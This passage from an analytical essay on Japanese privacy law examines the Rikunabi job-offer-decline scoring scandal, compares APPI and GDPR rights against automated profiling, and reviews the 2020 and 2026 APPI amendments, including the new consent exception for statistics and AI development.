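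A clearer notice might not have been enough either, because students who need a job are in a poor position to refuse. Miyashita notes the labour ministry's warning that a service like this might break the Employment Security Act even if the student had consented. On this point Japanese employment law may have protected the students better than Article 22, which accepts explicit consent if the safeguards are in place.

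Those safeguards would have had little practical value while the service stayed hidden, because students couldn't contest scores they didn't know existed. On 21 August 2019, more than two weeks after deciding to close the service, Recruit Career launched a website where students could check whether it had scored them.

### Accuracy, responsibility and sanctions

Miyashita ends his account of the case with a list of unsolved questions, including whether the predictions were accurate and free of bias. Recruit Career's August statement gives no error rate, and even a fairly accurate model could have harmed many students. If half of 1,000 applicants would decline an offer and the model classified 80 per cent of each half correctly, it would still mark 100 students who wanted the job as likely to refuse it.

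He also asks whether students could validly consent without being told about the scoring, and whether Recruit Career was merely processing data on the employers' behalf. The PPC partly answered the first question in August, when it called the privacy policy unclear and told the company to give users enough information to decide. The second question matters because Japanese law lets a company hand data to a contractor without the person's consent. Recruit Career had signed outsourcing contracts with its clients, but it designed the model and combined the clients' data with its own records of what students did on Rikunabi. Under the GDPR, a contractor that determines the purposes and means of processing becomes a controller.

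The employers were responsible too. In December the PPC criticised Recruit, Recruit Career's parent company, as a client of the service. Recruit Holdings reports that Recruit had not properly told applicants how it would use their information and had not properly examined whether it could lawfully pass their data to others.

Finally, Miyashita asks whether the sanctions were proportionate. The PPC issued recommendations and guidance, and the organisation that runs the PrivacyMark, a Japanese certificate for good data handling, revoked the one it had granted. The August recommendation was the PPC's first, according to MLex's *Recruit Career receives Japan privacy commission's first corrective recommendation for data misuse* (2019). Neither the PPC nor the PrivacyMark organisation imposed a fine, and in December Recruit Holdings expected no significant effect on its annual results. In Europe,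 by comparison, violating a right such as the one in Article 22 can bring the largest fines the GDPR allows. The scandal contributed to later changes in Japanese law.

### Explanations and trade secrets

Miyashita also asks what Recruit Career should have told students about the logic of its system. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require a controller that makes automated decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of an individual decision.

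A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract of 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice held on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see.

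In his 2019 slides, Miyashita suggests that trade law could obstruct such transparency. He cites Article 17 of the Japan–US Digital Trade Agreement, signed on 7 October 2019, as a ban on requiring access to source code and algorithms. The obstacle is smaller than his short note implies. Article 17 stops each country from demanding the code of software owned by the other country's people or companies as a condition for importing, selling or using that software. Regulators and courts can still demand the code for a specific investigation or case, and the article would not have protected a Japanese company's software from a Japanese regulator.

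Japan could therefore require companies to give the kind of explanation that the Austrian customer won. This wouldn't breach Article 17, because a person doesn't need a company's code to learn why it rejected her. A conflict would be more likely if Japan wanted to inspect the code of every American hiring system before allowing the system to be sold.

### Rights or self-government?

Yamamoto shares Miyashita's concern about profiling in hiring and lending, but he gives a different account of how the GDPR controls it. He argues that individual claims cannot be the main way of controlling profiling, because the rights are too vague and breaches are too hard to detect from outside. For example, if a model linked sleeping through lectures to good performance at work, an employer could explain a rejection by reporting the correlation, but the applicant would still not understand why it should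 count. Even if the law clearly required a human to review each rejection, an outsider could seldom tell whether anyone had really done so.

In his view, the GDPR deals with this largely by making companies govern themselves. Article 35 requires a controller to assess high-risk processing in advance, including whether it is necessary and how it might affect people's rights. Article 35 leaves out the word "solely", so an employer that relies on profiling to hire must make the assessment even if a human makes the final decision. The GDPR also encourages industry codes and certification, and the guidelines recommend regular audits of algorithms.

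Companies have a financial reason to take part, because authorities must consider such precautions when they set a fine. Yamamoto compares this with two 1998 US Supreme Court rulings on sexual harassment. They let an employer escape liability if it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use its procedures.

The Rikunabi case supports Miyashita's point about detection. The students couldn't assert rights against a secret score, and the company's own timeline shows that it suspended the service three weeks after an inquiry from the PPC. An honest assessment in early 2018 might have stopped the service before it started.

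But the case also shows how self-government can fail. Recruit Career admits that the service bypassed its normal product checks because it was a trial, and that its lawyers approved it without sufficient review by the parent company. Two departments each checked their own part of the privacy policy change, and nobody was responsible for the whole. The PrivacyMark prevented none of this. Yamamoto could fairly reply that the company lacked the incentive that large European fines provide.

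A defender of rights can answer that the law has become clearer since Yamamoto wrote. *SCHUFA* clarified when a score is a decision, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* clarified what a company must explain. Each case began when a company turned a person down and that person wanted to know why. Even if an assessment finds a system accurate for 95 per cent of applicants, the other 5 per cent still need a way to have their decisions corrected, which a right to contest them provides.

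Yamamoto accepts in a footnote that individual violations still matter, and he suggests using whistleblower protection to expose them. This is close to Miyashita's view that the law should protect individuals when their data is processed. Good procedures may reduce a company's fine under the GDPR, but they don't remove a rejected applicant's right to have a human review her case.

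## What Japanese law lacks and how it has changed

In October 2015, soon after the Diet amended the APPI, Miyashita described the Act in the newsletter *Privacy Laws & Business International Report* as "a charter of fundamental duties of the controllers and the processors", rather than a charter of data subjects' fundamental rights. (A processor is a contractor that handles data on a controller's behalf.) He repeated the sentence in his 2019 slides.

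Duties and rights overlap, since a person's right to see her file is also a company's duty to show it to her, but they can differ in who can enforce them. If only the PPC can enforce a duty, someone harmed by a breach can complain and hope that the PPC takes up her case, whereas if she has a right, she can go to the company herself and sue if it refuses her demand.

By this test, Miyashita's description was too sweeping even in 2015. In BUSINESS LAWYERS's *Asking Professor Katsuya Uga about the 2026 APPI Amendment* (2026), Katsuya Uga, a professor emeritus of the University of Tokyo who specialises in administrative and information law, explains that the 2015 amendment turned the individual's "request" into a claim that courts can enforce. Business groups feared a flood of lawsuits, but no such flood has come in nearly ten years. Miyashita's description fits profiling better, because the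 Act gave people no specific way to challenge what a company concludes from their data.

### A loan refused by a score

Suppose a lender's software gives an applicant a low score and rejects her without any human review. The table compares what she could demand under the GDPR and under the APPI as it stood in March 2026. The Japanese column follows Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose Japanese chapter is by the law firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto.

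| Her demand | GDPR | APPI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See the data the lender holds about her | Yes | Yes, unless this could harm someone or seriously interfere with the lender's business |
| Correct a false record | Yes | Yes, after the lender investigates |
| Make the lender stop using her data | In some cases | If the lender broke the Act, no longer needs the data or suffered a leak, or if the use may harm her rights or legitimate interests |
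| Learn how the system reached its result | Yes | No general right |
| Have a human reconsider the refusal | Yes | No general right |

If the software counted a debt she had already repaid, both laws would help her. But suppose every record is correct, and the software marked her down because people with similar records often default. The right to correction under the APPI would not help her, because no record is false. She could ask the lender to stop using her data, but that would not get her the loan. Under the GDPR, she could require the lender to have a person review her case and could explain to them why the pattern doesn't fit her, though the lender might still refuse.

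The difference is smaller if a loan officer seriously reviews the application first, because the European applicant then has no right under Article 22 to a second review.

### The gap that Europe noticed

The Japanese government knew about this gap before Miyashita wrote his 2015 article. In a policy outline of 24 June 2014, its IT strategy headquarters left the scope of profiling for later discussion. The government would first consider what harm was occurring, how well companies regulated themselves and what other countries were doing.

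The question came up again when the EU considered an adequacy decision for Japan, which is a finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. On 5 December 2018, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, noted that Japan had no general rules on automated decisions and profiling. Eight days later, the European Parliament expressed concern about the same gap and added that only certain sectors had their own rules.

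The European Commission adopted the decision anyway on 23 January 2019. It found that the APPI, together with supplementary rules for European data and assurances from the Japanese government, gave protection "essentially equivalent" to the GDPR's. It reasoned that the European company that had collected the data would usually make any automated decision itself, so the GDPR would apply. It also pointed to Japanese supervisory guidelines that require major banks to explain why they refuse a loan.

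The first part of this reasoning makes sense for data sent from Europe, but it does not help a Japanese applicant dealing with a Japanese lender. She could get an explanation under the banking guidelines but not a new decision, and the guidelines would not help her if an employer had rejected her.

In his slides, Miyashita treats the lack of rules on profiling as an issue the adequacy decision left open. He contrasts the APPI with Convention 108+ on several points, including the treaty's rights concerning automated decisions and the reasoning behind them, which would help the loan applicant directly. He also lists free, specific, informed and unambiguous consent, special protection for data about trade union membership and sexual life, and help for data subjects whatever their nationality or residence. He asks, without answering, whether the Convention could work as a condition of adequacy.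 The GDPR already requires the Commission to consider a country's international commitments.

### The 2020 amendment

The Diet amended the APPI again in June 2020, and the changes took effect in April 2022. One change clearly strengthened the position of individuals, who could previously make a company stop using their data only if it had broken certain rules. They can now also do so if the use may harm their rights or legitimate interests. This is closer to the European right to object, but in Japan the individual has to give a reason to expect harm, whereas in Europe the controller has to justify continuing. The company may also refuse if stopping would be too costly or difficult, as long as it protects the individual's interests in another way.

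The amendment also banned companies from using personal information in ways that may encourage unlawful or unfair acts. This imposes a broad duty on companies, but a breach also gives the person affected grounds to demand that the company stop. The ban could cover a lender whose scoring unlawfully discriminates, but is unlikely to cover one whose scores are merely unreliable.

A third change dealt with data that become personal only when the recipient links them to a person, as happened with the cookie data in Rikunabi's early scoring of students. A company that expects the recipient to make such a link must now confirm that the person has consented to the transfer. She can refuse the transfer, but if she agrees to it, she has no veto over a score later calculated from the data.

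### What the 2026 amendment adds

The Diet passed the next amendment on 10 July 2026, and the government promulgated it a week later as Act No. 56. Watanabe (2026), a lawyer at the Miyake law firm, explains it article by article in *Personal Information Protection Act News No. 22*. Some penalties take effect on 17 January 2027. The government can delay most of the rest until 16 July 2028, so people can't use the new rights yet.

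The biometric rules create the clearest new right. They mainly concern facial feature data, which a system extracts from a person's face to recognise them, often without their noticing. Subject to exceptions, people will be able to demand that a company stop using these data even if it has done nothing wrong. The company will also have to publish its name and address, its purpose, the features it records and how to make a request, so a sign that only announces face recognition won't be enough.

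Critics in the Diet noticed the paradox that a company may have to scan a person's face again to find and delete her data. The government replied that the company may do so temporarily and only for that purpose.

These rules would apply to Miyashita's example of a bookshop looking for shoplifters, but probably not to his taxi screen, which doesn't try to recognise the passenger. The new right thus protects people more against being identified than against having things inferred about them, which is his main concern.

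Children under 16 also gain a right to stop the use of their data without having to show a breach, again with exceptions. In most cases their parents or other legal representatives will consent and make requests for them, and companies must prioritize the child's best interests. Uga welcomes this but wants rules for cases such as child abuse, where the parent's interests conflict with the child's.

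Other parts of the amendment create duties without matching rights. Companies may not misuse or dishonestly obtain information that lets them contact a particular person, such as a telephone number or an online identifier, even if it doesn't count as personal information. According to Watanabe, the rights to see, correct or stop the use of data do not automatically extend to such information. Contractors may not use a client's data for anything beyond the work they were hired to do.

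The administrative fines, the first in the APPI, also enforce duties. They cover four kinds of breach:

- supplying personal information to someone likely to use it unlawfully, and similar misuse
- obtaining personal information by deception or other improper means
- passing on personal data without the required consent
- misusing data received under the new exception for statistics and AI

The PPC can impose a fine only if the company failed to take due care, the breach affected more than 1,000 people and the harm was not minor. The fine is based on what the company gained from the breach, not on its sales. The PPC will also be able to order a company to notify the people affected, which may matter more to them than the fine.

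The amendment contains no rule on automated decisions. In *Personal Information Protection Act News No. 21*, Watanabe (2026) lists profiling among the matters that legislators put off. Twelve years after the 2014 outline, committees of both Houses passed resolutions asking the government to keep studying how to regulate profiling, in light of foreign law. The committees mentioned companies that infer sensitive facts about people, such as their beliefs, from the advertisements they view and the things they buy.

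### Sharing data for statistics and AI

Companies normally need a person's consent to give her data to someone else. The most disputed part of the amendment removes this requirement if the recipient uses the data only to produce statistics or for similar work, including some AI development. The recipient may look for general patterns in a large body of data, but the result must not be information about an individual.

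A company could therefore share purchase records so that another company could study spending by age group. The exception would not cover scoring one shopper's creditworthiness, and Watanabe says it generally excludes AI that scores individual job applicants too. But the exception's limits don't apply if a lender scores loan applicants using data it lawfully holds without relying on the exception.

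The exception replaces consent with duties, which the PPC (2026) sets out in *Basic Approach to Cabinet Orders and Rules*, a document of 1 October. Both companies must publish their names and what they plan to do, and agree in writing that the transfer is only for this purpose. The recipient may not use the data for anything else or pass them on under the exception, and it must delete what it no longer needs. The PPC's outline also shows individuals asking the supplier to stop sharing their data and the recipient to stop using them. But individuals would first have to find out about the transfer, and the companies only have to publish a notice and need not contact each person.

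Sensitive data are included. The government accepted in the Diet that a hospital could supply unpublished medical histories with names attached. It explained that removing names in advance can be difficult when records have no regular structure (Watanabe 2026, *Personal Information Protection Act News No. 19*). Supplying names would be unlawful if they are plainly unnecessary and easy to remove. The minister, a former emergency doctor, gave the example of scans used to follow pancreatic cancer, where patients' names aren't needed.

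### The dispute over the law

Supporters argue that individual consent doesn't work for large collections of data. Uga says that a developer gathering material from the web can hardly exclude every sensitive fact or ask everyone mentioned for consent, and that conscientious companies are the most likely to hold back. George Shishido, a constitutional lawyer on a government council for digital reform, welcomed the bill in April as a way to gain more from data while protecting rights through better governance (Shishido 2026, *Opinion for the 13th Meeting*).

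In July, Shishido (2026) added in *Opinion for the 14th Meeting* that much of the criticism was really about how developers train AI on shared data and how people use it afterwards. This is a fair answer to some critics, but it also shows why the lack of rules on profiling matters, since a model that contains no information about a loan applicant may still help a lender reject her.

Uga most values the steps towards stronger enforcement, since the PPC had issued only one emergency order in about twenty years. But he criticises the decision to exempt poor security from the fines, which will let a company keep the money it saved on security even if it then leaks its customers' data.

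He also regrets that the government dropped collective actions, in which approved consumer groups would sue on behalf of many people. Business groups feared abusive lawsuits. Uga replies that consumer groups bring only about five injunction cases a year under existing consumer law, and that the PPC, with some 240 staff, can't detect every breach. Collective actions would suit profiling because a biased score may harm each person too little to justify an individual lawsuit, and those affected may not know about it. But the APPI has no rule on most automated decisions for these actions to enforce.

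Critics in the Diet concentrated on medical records. They argued that an older law lets only certified businesses handle medical data for research and development, while the new exception would open such data to uncertified ones. The government replied that the two laws have different purposes. The health ministry added that meeting the exception's conditions would not automatically release a doctor from the duty of confidentiality. The Japan Medical Association called the plan "extremely dangerous", according to *Commercial Use without Consent* in the business magazine FACTA (2026).

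An expert witness objected that training an AI model does not make the data anonymous, since someone may be able to recover personal information from the model. The government considered this risk extremely low because the exception requires results that no longer correspond to any individual. But a legal requirement doesn't show that developers can meet it. The Upper House committee responded to the objection by asking the government to consider what models might reveal or infer.

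In *The APPI Amendment Will Advance AI Development, But*, Yuasa (2026), head of Meiji University's graduate school of governance, reports the view that a shortage of training data has contributed to Japan's lag in AI. However, he warns that using data without consent increases the risk of privacy violations and crime.

*Regulate AI's Human Rights Violations* (Akahata, 2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, reports an exchange about profiling on 17 June. Mikishi Daimon, a Communist member of the Upper House, cited an American lawsuit alleging that Workday's hiring software had discriminated by race, age and disability and rejected applicants automatically. He asked how the bill would regulate such profiling. The head of the PPC's secretariat pointed to the existing ban on improper use, which covers unlawful discrimination. When pressed to go further, the digital minister said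 only that the GDPR was a very useful reference.

The Upper House committee approved the bill on 8 July with the votes of the Liberal Democrats, the Japan Innovation Party, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai, according to Akahata's *APPI Amendment Bill Passes Committee* (2026). The committee had first rejected a motion to exclude sensitive data from the exception.

No 2025 or 2026 statement by Miyashita on the amendment has been found. The government's *Summary of Opinions* (2025) on the PPC's review of the Act, which covers submissions up to 16 April 2025, includes eight experts, among them Yamamoto but not Miyashita. Both Houses heard expert witnesses in 2026, but Watanabe does not name them, so it is unclear whether Miyashita testified.
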